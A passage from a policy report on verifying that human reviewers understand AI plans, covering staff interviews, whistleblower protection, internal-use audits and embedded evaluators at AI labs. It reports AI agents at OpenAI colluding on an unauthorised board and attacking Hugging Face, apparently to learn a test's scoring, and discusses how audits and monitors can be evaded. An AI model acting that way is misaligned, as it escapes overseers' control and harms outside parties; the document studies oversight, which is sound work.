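Part of the calculation needs no interviews. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released software that does it in a few seconds from a model's design, without the trained weights. A's engineers could run it on their own computers while the neutral body watched and took away only the result. The neutral body would still need staff to confirm that the design used was that of the model in the records.

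Interviews would probably be enough to catch a switch to latent reasoning, because many engineers would know whether anything except text passes from one step to the next. Interviews are much less likely to establish whether a new model is two or three times as deep as the last one, because that depends on settings and on how one measures depth. B would want the software's result as well for that question.

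## Interviewing staff and protecting those who report breaches

Interviews can reveal a breach even when the person interviewed is unaware of it. For example, an engineer may tell an interviewer how many times a model repeats its layers without realising that the number matters. If it differs from the number that A declared, her answer reveals a breach. A colleague who knows that the declared number is false becomes a whistleblower by reporting it to the neutral body. Baker and colleagues treat interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate and largely independent layers of verification.

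In an interview, B chooses whom to question and what to ask, so it can learn something even from staff who are loyal to A if they slip up or contradict one another. A whistleblower can report a breach that B never thought to ask about, but she has to be willing to take the risk of reporting it.

Researchers disagree about how well interviews and whistleblowing work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that both methods have strong precedents, are likely to be effective, and can verify many kinds of claim, from how a developer works to how many chips a factory makes. Baker and colleagues consider them simple but call their effectiveness unclear. Interviews fail if accomplices can lie undetected, and whistleblowing depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Both reports focus mostly on breaches such as a secret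 training run, where the people involved know they are breaking the rules. Reviewers who approve an opaque plan may not know this, so the more cautious view better fits a rule that humans must understand the plans.

### Questions with answers that B can check

If an interviewer asks a reviewer whether she understood a plan, she will say yes and probably mean it. B should ask for things that it can compare with the decision records or with somebody else's answer:

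- "You approved this plan on 12 March. What was it going to change, and what would have made you refuse it?"
- "Which plan in the past month did you find hardest to follow, and what did you do about it?"
- "What happened to the last plan that you refused?"
- "Which AI systems does your team use, and which of them act before anyone has reviewed a plan?"
- "What do you do when there are more plans in the queue than you can read?"
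- "How did you prepare for this interview, and who helped you?"

Asking the reviewer about 12 March takes ten minutes, while a full examination takes days of an auditor's time. Her answer can't show that she understood the plan, but if A recorded that she studied it for four hours and asked nine questions, she should remember one of them. B can also ask about refusals. If she remembers turning down a plan to merge two depots in May, and A's records contain no refusal that month, then either her memory is wrong or A left something out. B can ask the second reviewer about it.

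B should also put the question about systems to people outside the review team, such as whoever pays the computing bills. Suppose three engineers each name the same six systems and a fourth adds "the night scheduler", which he may think of as an ordinary tool. The scheduler may be harmless, since the agreement exempts small actions, but B now knows to ask what it does and who approves it.

A will brief its staff before they talk to a rival's inspectors, as any company would, and B can't treat that as a breach. But if five people use the same unusual phrase in separate interviews, they have probably learned it from a script, and the inspectors should ask them about routine details that nobody would think to rehearse.

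Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help one day, but warn that the technology could be abused. Lie detectors would also produce mostly false alarms, so A and B would do better to ban them. If a machine were right 90% of the time and five of A's 500 staff were lying, it would flag four or five liars and about 50 honest people.

### Conditions for talking freely

Proposals for verifying AI agreements call for interviewing staff in a neutral place and within an agreed scope. They also call for guarantees of safety, regular private contact and, where the party being checked is a state, asylum for staff.

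A controls its own building, so it can see who enters a meeting room and how long they stay. An office rented by the neutral body would be better, provided that A's staff have an ordinary reason to go there. Routine interviews would give them one. If the neutral body sees ten of A's 500 staff each week, in random order, it will see everyone within 50 weeks. Each interview should last the same time, say 45 minutes, whether or not the employee reports a breach, so that A learns nothing from the visit. Staff with urgent news can't wait up to a year, so there should also be a telephone line or website that A cannot monitor.

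The scope protects both A and the employee. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as narrowly scoped and non-public, so staff report particular matters to a particular body and not to a newspaper. In A's case, staff could always discuss how people reviewed a plan, whether the records are accurate and which systems act without review, but they would not have to describe the training methods. A and B need to write this list in advance, because an employee who has to guess the limits will probably say nothing.

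The guarantees for A's staff would protect their jobs and shares and cover any lawsuit for breach of confidence. A state can do far worse than sack someone, and its courts may not protect a citizen who has reported it to a foreign power. Another country would then have to promise asylum in advance to her and her family, since she is unlikely to speak if they stay behind.

### Iraqi scientists and the UN inspectors

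The UN inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 had most of these rights on paper. Security Council Resolution 1441 allowed them to interview anyone they chose, in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help the person's family travel too. They wanted to know whether Iraq still had programmes to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the scientists who had once worked on such weapons were the obvious people to ask.

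Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological weapons inspectors, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for interviews. They would speak only at the Iraqi agency that handled the inspections, or at least with an Iraqi official present. Blix suggested they might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. Three people dropped this condition just before he visited Baghdad in early February, and he found their interviews informative. By 7 March his team had asked 38 people, and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week.

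The scientists accepted when Iraq was under the most pressure to look cooperative, which suggests that the government had more influence on these decisions than they did. Blix told the Council that it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq and that he would soon request interviews abroad. The inspectors left on 18 March, just before the American-led invasion, without having held any interviews abroad.

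American officials had presented the intimidation of scientists as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the invasion, an American-led search team found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Most of the scientists therefore had much less to hide than their fear suggested. If A's staff ask for a company lawyer in the room, B should not count the request as evidence of a breach, because they may only be worried about their jobs.

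The scientists' wish for a witness is also a reason not to give interviewees a recording or transcript. If an employee can prove what she said, A can demand the proof. A secret ballot works the same way, because nobody can buy or punish a vote that the voter can't prove. The neutral body should keep sealed notes that nobody from A can see. However, A can later dispute what the employee said, so B will need other evidence before it accuses A of anything.

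It would need that evidence anyway, because some reports are false. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The American secretary of state relied on his account in a speech to the Security Council in February 2003. In 2011 the engineer admitted that he had made it up. Offering asylum and money makes it easier for honest people to come forward, but it also gives people a reason to invent reports.

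False reports could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose A has never broken the rule, but each of its 500 staff has a 0.2% chance per year of making a mistaken or malicious report. B would still receive at least one false report in about 63% of years. Reports should therefore include a specific plan, date or person, so that the neutral body can compare them with the decision records.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

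Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. The dispute that followed shows how hard it can be for outsiders to distinguish a leak from a report about safety.

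OpenAI believed that a news story about the design of Astra resulted from a leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, the company's security team called three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to write to an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The outside researcher denies being the source of any leak.

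The three say the company gave them different reasons for their dismissals, none in writing. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. The reason given for Wang's dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three deny leaking the story and say they believe they never went beyond the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They connect the dismissals with their outside contacts and their campaign to keep models monitorable, and say former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

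OpenAI rejects this. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says it also uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes, that the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising them. It has not published the evidence because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

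Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since a person can campaign for outside scrutiny and also mishandle a document. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that OpenAI's remaining staff are in a similar position, because a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. Staff can therefore become afraid even if the company did nothing wrong. In a public message to her former colleagues, quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang said that "you could be next, without being told why".

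A and B could avoid some of this by giving staff an approved channel that A can't read, so that nobody has to choose between a channel the employer monitors and one it forbids. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and A's staff would need the same. If A dismisses someone within a year of an interview or a report, it should have to show its reasons to the neutral body in confidence. The confidentiality would answer a company's objection that employment matters are private. The neutral body would also need to check when A decided on the dismissal, since an employee who expects to lose his job might file a report to protect himself.

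### What an interviewer may repeat

Outside assessors can also learn of a problem but be unable to publish it. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

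According to an Apollo announcement quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The term has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or reveal a secret by accident. It would matter little in an interview about layers, because Apollo could confirm the number of layers from a file. But suppose one of A's reviewers says, "I signed the battery plan and I had no idea why it would work." No file contains that fact. A would have to attest to its own breach, or the interviewer would have to establish it by testing her, and she may have read up on the plan by then. Apollo could still report a refusal, so readers would know that something was missing,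 though not what.

B can accept limits on publication that protect A's secrets, but not limits on what the interviewer tells the neutral body. A could have two weeks to reply to an employee's statement, and the neutral body would then receive both the statement and the reply.

The other restriction is worse for whistleblowers. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that they have a process for getting statements on what they learn informally, and that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet. The pilot is meant to assess models, so it is a little unfair to judge it as a reporting channel. But if a comprehension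 rule included the same term, A would learn that an employee wanted to talk before she had said anything.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has the opposite default. Hindustan Times reports that employees should share information with METR unless it falls into certain categories. One is model design, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak, so an employee following that rule could not answer B's questions about layers.

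### Fifty insiders or five hundred

The estimate for engineers who know a model's true depth works for any breach. If *n* people know of it, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody has measured *p* for AI companies, so 1% is only an illustration. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 50 insiders reports a breach within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so A could hide it more often than not. With 500 insiders, the chance of a report is about 99%.

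Fear lowers each person's chance of reporting. If that chance falls from 1% to 0.1%, the probability that at least one of 500 insiders reports is about 39%, the same as for 50 unafraid insiders.

Fear also affects everyone at the same time, so the insiders' decisions are no longer independent. Suppose that in half of all years A's staff are too frightened to report anything, and that in the other half each has a 2% chance. The average is still 1%, but the results are quite different:

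| People who know | Each decides independently | Fear silences everyone half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, B gains nothing from the extra 4,500 people, because whatever silences one of them silences them all.

While a contract forbids former employees to criticise a company, outsiders can learn almost nothing from their silence. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, described the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge the ban, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said that the company had removed such clauses in May of that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives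 US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

A would also be unlikely to pick people for a secret project at random, and the colleagues it trusted would probably have a much lower *p* than the rest. As AI systems do more of the work, a project that once needed 500 people may need 50, which in the independent case cuts the chance of a report from 99% to 39%. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements, which might partly make up for having fewer people who could report a breach. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years' research, but possibly extremely difficult for much more capable ones. B would also have to check how A had trained the systems, since A could train them not to refuse.

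All these figures are based on the number of people who know about the breach. Hundreds of the supermarket's staff would carry out the battery plan by driving bread to the depots on Monday or changing the price of milk, without noticing anything wrong. Only the reviewers could know that they had not understood the plan. With two reviewers, the chance of a report in a year is about 2%, and each would have to report her own breach.

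A reviewer may not know that she has misunderstood a plan. If she is as confident as most of the people who missed the hidden defect in the Python experiment, she has nothing to report and can answer every question honestly without revealing the problem. When two people review a plan, each may also sign it because she assumes the other understood the difficult part.

Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a breach that A has organised than an honest misunderstanding, which B has to rely on tests to detect. If A wants its 50 reviewers to sign plans without reading them, it has to tell them to, or set a quota that nobody could meet while reading the plans. Either way, 50 people have something to report. An engineer whom A asks to backdate an approval also knows that he is falsifying a record.

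But it can make such misunderstandings easier to admit. The neutral body could give every reviewer a short description of the battery plan and ask whether she has approved anything like it. A and B could also agree on an amnesty under which a reviewer who reports her own approval within a month is not punished, and A only has to put the plan back in the queue.

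## Auditing how AI is used inside an organisation

A's reviewers and engineers can describe only the AI systems they know about. To find out what all of A's systems do, and which can act before a reviewer has seen a plan, the neutral body has to send auditors into A's offices to examine the systems, logs and reviews.

### Why internal use matters most

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them to customers, so problems can appear there first. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a long-running model in July 2026 revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to write new tests.

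Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this can be too late, because a model with bad aims might already have set itself running inside the company without permission or tampered with its successor's training. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example whether its monitors cover every use.

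Internal plans can also have longer-lasting effects. A wrong ice cream order loses the supermarket a weekend's sales, but if a reviewer wrongly approves a change to how A trains its next model, the mistake can affect every plan that model proposes. AI systems are doing more of the work of developing new models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building its own successors. A company may also ask its systems which products to launch, whom to hire, or how to respond to a rival's inspectors.

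Anthropic reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once on a single platform in September 2026. If A ran as many, and each proposed one consequential plan a week, each of A's 50 reviewers would have 600 plans to review a week and four minutes for each. Most agents probably do nothing that needs a reviewer, so the real load could be far lower. The auditors can't estimate it until they know what each agent can do.

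### Listing the systems and their permissions

The auditors should first ask A for a list of its AI systems. Each entry should give the model, its settings, the teams that use it, and what the system can do without human approval, such as changing shared code, starting a training run, spending money or sending messages outside the company.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that auditors can reach correct conclusions about the system they examined that don't hold for the company as a whole. A developer keeps many versions of its models, including saved copies from different stages of training, research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. If the auditors examine only the flagship, they may miss the riskiest system. Changing a setting or adding a tool can also alter what a system does even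 though the model is the same, and components that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

Suppose A lists 40 AI systems, and 12 of them can change A's training code. For nine of the 12, the software holds each change until a reviewer approves it. The other three can approve their own changes, because an engineer lent them his permissions and nobody took them back. The auditors can find this by comparing A's list with the accounts on its code store, payment system and computing cluster. Every agent's account should match an entry on the list, with the same permissions. The auditors can then have one of the nine attempt a harmless change and see whether the software stops it.

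These checks would show whether a plan has to wait for a reviewer, but not what the reviewer does while it waits. The list goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for decisions, once or twice a year. They also recommend extra reviews triggered by major training runs, releases and incidents, and using software to monitor settings continuously. A could automatically alert the auditors whenever an agent gains a permission, which would have caught the three systems in the spring.

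### What the logs showed at OpenAI

The auditors also need the tools and logs that A's staff use every day: the review queue, the history of code changes, the agents' transcripts and the internal chat. The chat may be the best evidence of whether people understand the plans. If a reviewer asked a colleague "do you see why this works?" an hour before she signed the battery plan, and he answered "no, but it scored highest", the auditors would have strong evidence that she approved the plan without understanding it. Staff will be more careful about what they write once they know that auditors can read the chat, so A would also have to keep messages from before then. OpenAI's current outside assessors can't read its internal chat, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack".

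The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much auditors can learn from logs. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's records of the incident. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The logs also gave some evidence of why the agents attacked. OpenAI said the models expected to find solutions to their exercises at Hugging Face, whereas METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scoring worked. A list of approvals would not have revealed this, because no person had approved the attack.

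The investigators had trouble getting complete logs from OpenAI. According to Reuters, they had planned to spend two days there but spent six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The gaps may have been innocent, since a company has a lot to find just after an incident. At A, the auditors should copy the logs directly from A's systems instead of waiting for A to hand them over, and should also ask for A's own list of incidents. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

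The logs were also too long for the investigators to read in full. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours to read 70,000 messages. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, enough for about a quarter of them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output often left out key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand.

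The auditors would therefore face the same difficulty as a reviewer with six minutes and an AI helper. They could have AI tools flag suspicious messages and read a random sample of the rest themselves. If they read 300 unflagged messages and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged messages were bad. In a set of 70,000, that could still mean about 700 bad messages.

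### Watching reviews as they happen

The auditors should spend some days beside A's reviewers. They would see whether a reviewer opens the simulation files or only the summary, whether she asks an AI helper to judge the plan for her, and whether a manager comes by to ask when the queue will be empty. Little of this would appear in the logs.

Reviewers will probably work more carefully when an auditor is watching. Auditors can gauge the effect by comparing review times in the logs. If reviewers spend 52 minutes on a plan during the visit but spent 14 minutes on similar plans the month before, the auditors should not treat the visit as typical, and they can ask A to explain the difference.

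An auditor can also ask a reviewer, just after she approves a plan, what would make it fail. This takes five minutes, and she can't blame a poor answer on a fading memory. The question tests whether she understood the plan, while the inventory, the logs and the observation show only whether A has a working process and whether people follow it.

Auditors who stay for months disturb reviewers less, because the reviewers get used to them. Amodei cites supervisors who sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. But an auditor who has got to know the same reviewers over a year may find it hard to fail them, so the neutral body should periodically move its auditors between A and B or bring in new ones.

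### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditors took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | What the auditors can use | Length | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, through the interface that customers' software uses, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
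| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Months at least | Long-running concealment, secret training runs, problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
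| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1 the auditors trust most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. B can't assume that about a rival. Brundage and colleagues say that even an AAL-3 audit would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to work against a well-resourced organisation that is trying to cheat, and they suggest it may one day be needed to check cooperation between the United States and China.

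So to support a claim about a distrustful rival, B would need AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible at the time but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3, on the same condition, and the first half of 2026 for AAL-2.

AAL-2 would still be useful to B because it can uncover negligence and gaps between a company's policies and what its staff do. Many breaches of a comprehension rule would be of this kind. For example, a reviewer who wrongly believes she understood a plan isn't hiding anything from the auditors. A clean AAL-2 report would be evidence that A's reviewing isn't careless, but not that A is honest.

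None of the four levels includes a test of reviewers' understanding. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an AAL-2 auditor concluding that a company followed its "release gate", the approval that a model needs before deployment. A could follow its gate perfectly and still approve the battery plan. However, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to check a company's own safety claims, so if A claimed that its reviewers understood every consequential plan, the auditors would have to find a way to check that claim. They could use the examinations that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

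At 45 hours each, 300 examinations would take 13,500 hours of experts' time a year. At $200 an hour, that would add $2.7 million a year to the cost of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The examinations could therefore cost more than a whole AAL-2 audit. A leading AI company could afford them but would have trouble finding the experts.

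### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. It is also the nearest thing to the audit that B needs, because if Anthropic promised that its reviewers understood its systems' plans, the evaluators would check that promise too.

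Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Reuters reported that Anthropic was then still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Anthropic's arrangement with METR excludes information about model design. METR could still examine how people review plans, but it would need some way other than interviews to check a model's opaque serial depth.

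METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month-long pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside a company might run outside its control. The pilot shows that rivals will sometimes let the same outsider examine them all, as A and B would also have to do. But METR was examining how the agents might misbehave, so B could not have learned from it whether anyone understood the agents' plans.

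OpenAI's chief executive also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The table shows what each examines and how that could help with a comprehension rule.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it could add to a comprehension audit |
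|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them in training, in tests and in internal use | Evidence of whether their written reasoning would reveal the attempt |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which rewards shape the model | Failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A judgment on how far to trust a company's tests of its own models |
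| Goodfire | Models' internal states during training | Evidence of whether written reasons match the computation |

Access varies between the four. In a company post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce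 says this is not employee-like access. The two organisations intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access.

Apollo has four months. According to UA.News, its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. The two sides already disagree about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If A and B defined the scope this loosely, they would have the same dispute within weeks.

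METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns. The newsletter thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Even if Goodfire's findings are excellent, B would not accept an auditor that A had considered buying.

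OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. That is reasonable for a pilot, and outsiders will see things they generally could not see before. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, Transluce's six weeks come closest to AAL-1, although the transcripts and safety documents are more typical of AAL-2. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They also won't check whether its staff understood a plan before approving it. B would learn something about the models from these agreements, but very little about the reviewers.

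### Who controls the report

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. Reuters reported in October that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication, and that as of 5 October they were still asking for strict control. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry information to rivals.

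Both companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI says that it does not seek to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions. An agreement between A and B should not copy Anthropic's rule for new firms, because the neutral body's auditors will be new to both at the start, when A and B have little reason to trust each other.

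Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety and security will receive the full findings. The same restriction would defeat an audit of A's internal use if B received only the public report. A and B could adapt this arrangement by having the neutral body, instead of the committee, receive the unredacted report and tell B whether A had kept the rule. A could then withhold as much as it liked from the public.

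Auditors may also soften a report without any redaction. METR and Redwood say that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, and that the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A paid auditor might not have disclosed this. To remove the temptation to soften a report, the agreement should give auditors the right to come back regardless of what they write.

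Who pays the auditors matters for the same reason. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desks. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the higher levels. A and B could each pay half of the neutral body's costs several years in advance, so that neither could punish it by cutting off its funding.

Two other measures the companies have discussed would cause difficulties for A and B. One is to have the company's employees observe evaluators as they work. A reviewer is unlikely to tell an auditor that she did not understand a plan while a colleague from the security team is standing beside them. The other is to stop evaluators from working at two developers at once. The neutral body could comply by keeping separate teams at A and B, but the teams would then need to grade some of the same plans to make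 sure they applied the same standard.

### What the law requires

No law in force or in preparation appears to require anyone to test whether people understand an AI system's plans. The voluntary White House Accord doesn't either. Its signatories accept an outside auditor, but the one-page text doesn't specify how auditors should work, as Reuters notes. OpenAI has said that its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. If so, a company can partly meet those commitments with assessors who never watch a reviewer at work. An auditor under the accord could choose to examine reviewers, but a signatory doesn't have to allow it.

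Amodei's proposed legislation would cover internal use more directly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the legislation would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors. The wait would give reviewers time to study the model's plans, but nobody would have to check that they did. The embedded evaluators Amodei also wants could check this if their duties included it.

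Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (formerly SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. These developers must send state officials a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The assessments must cover the risk that a model will get around human oversight. But the company writes both the assessments and the summary, so officials would learn its opinion of its own systems but not whether its reviewers understand them.

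Each of these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that California and New York don't have. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and lists any serious departures. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. An ordinary audit would test whether the company has a process and follows it.

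A could make the Illinois audit more useful to B by adding the comprehension rule to the framework for managing catastrophic risks that the Act requires large developers to publish and follow. If A included the rule as a safeguard against its systems acting on dangerous plans, the auditor would probably have to judge whether A had kept it. What the auditor checked would depend on the rule's wording. The auditor could just count signatures if the framework required only that a qualified person approve each plan, but would need to see test results if it required reviewers to pass an independent test on a random sample of plans. If A broke the rule, it would also risk action by the state's attorney general, which is a stronger incentive than anything B could threaten. B would still see only the redacted report, unless A agreed to let the neutral body read the full version.

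## Inspecting plans without exposing secrets

An auditor who reads A's plans to check whether people understood them also learns what A is about to do. A might accept that for a routine purchase, but it would be much less willing to reveal how it intends to train its next model. A state would be similarly reluctant to reveal a plan for moving its submarines.

Evidence that proves compliance can also make the party that supplies it less secure, so even honest parties have reasons to withhold it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

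### Why somebody has to read the plan

Inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips compute, and can check some limits on training without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart point out that groups of chips training a large model must exchange far more data than groups that only answer text requests. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta published in 2024, they estimate that each group of 128 chips exchanges 131 gigabytes a second when training and 85 kilobytes a second when answering requests, a ratio of about 1.5 million to one. Even if training methods improve greatly, they expect a ratio of about 150 to one. An agreement could therefore require slow connections between groups, and an inspector could check the network equipment.

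Nothing similar separates an understood plan from an opaque one, so somebody has to read the plan and question the person who approved it.

A and B can limit who reads a plan and what B is told afterwards. Exempting secret plans wouldn't solve the problem, because it would give A a reason to call its most doubtful plans secret. The estimates in this table are from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), except where another source is given.

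| Method | What B receives | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | A view of the plan with agreed parts hidden | Available now |
| Cleared inspectors from a neutral body | A verdict from people who read the whole plan | Available now |
| Secure computer | The result of a program that both sides approved | Works on a small scale; one to four years for secure tests of models, one to six for a data centre that both sides trust |
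| Cryptographic proof | Proof that a computation gave the stated result | Five to ten years for routine use, according to *Beyond Training* |
| AI inspector | One finding from a model that read everything | One to four years, if the model can be both capable and trustworthy |

### Hiding parts of the plan

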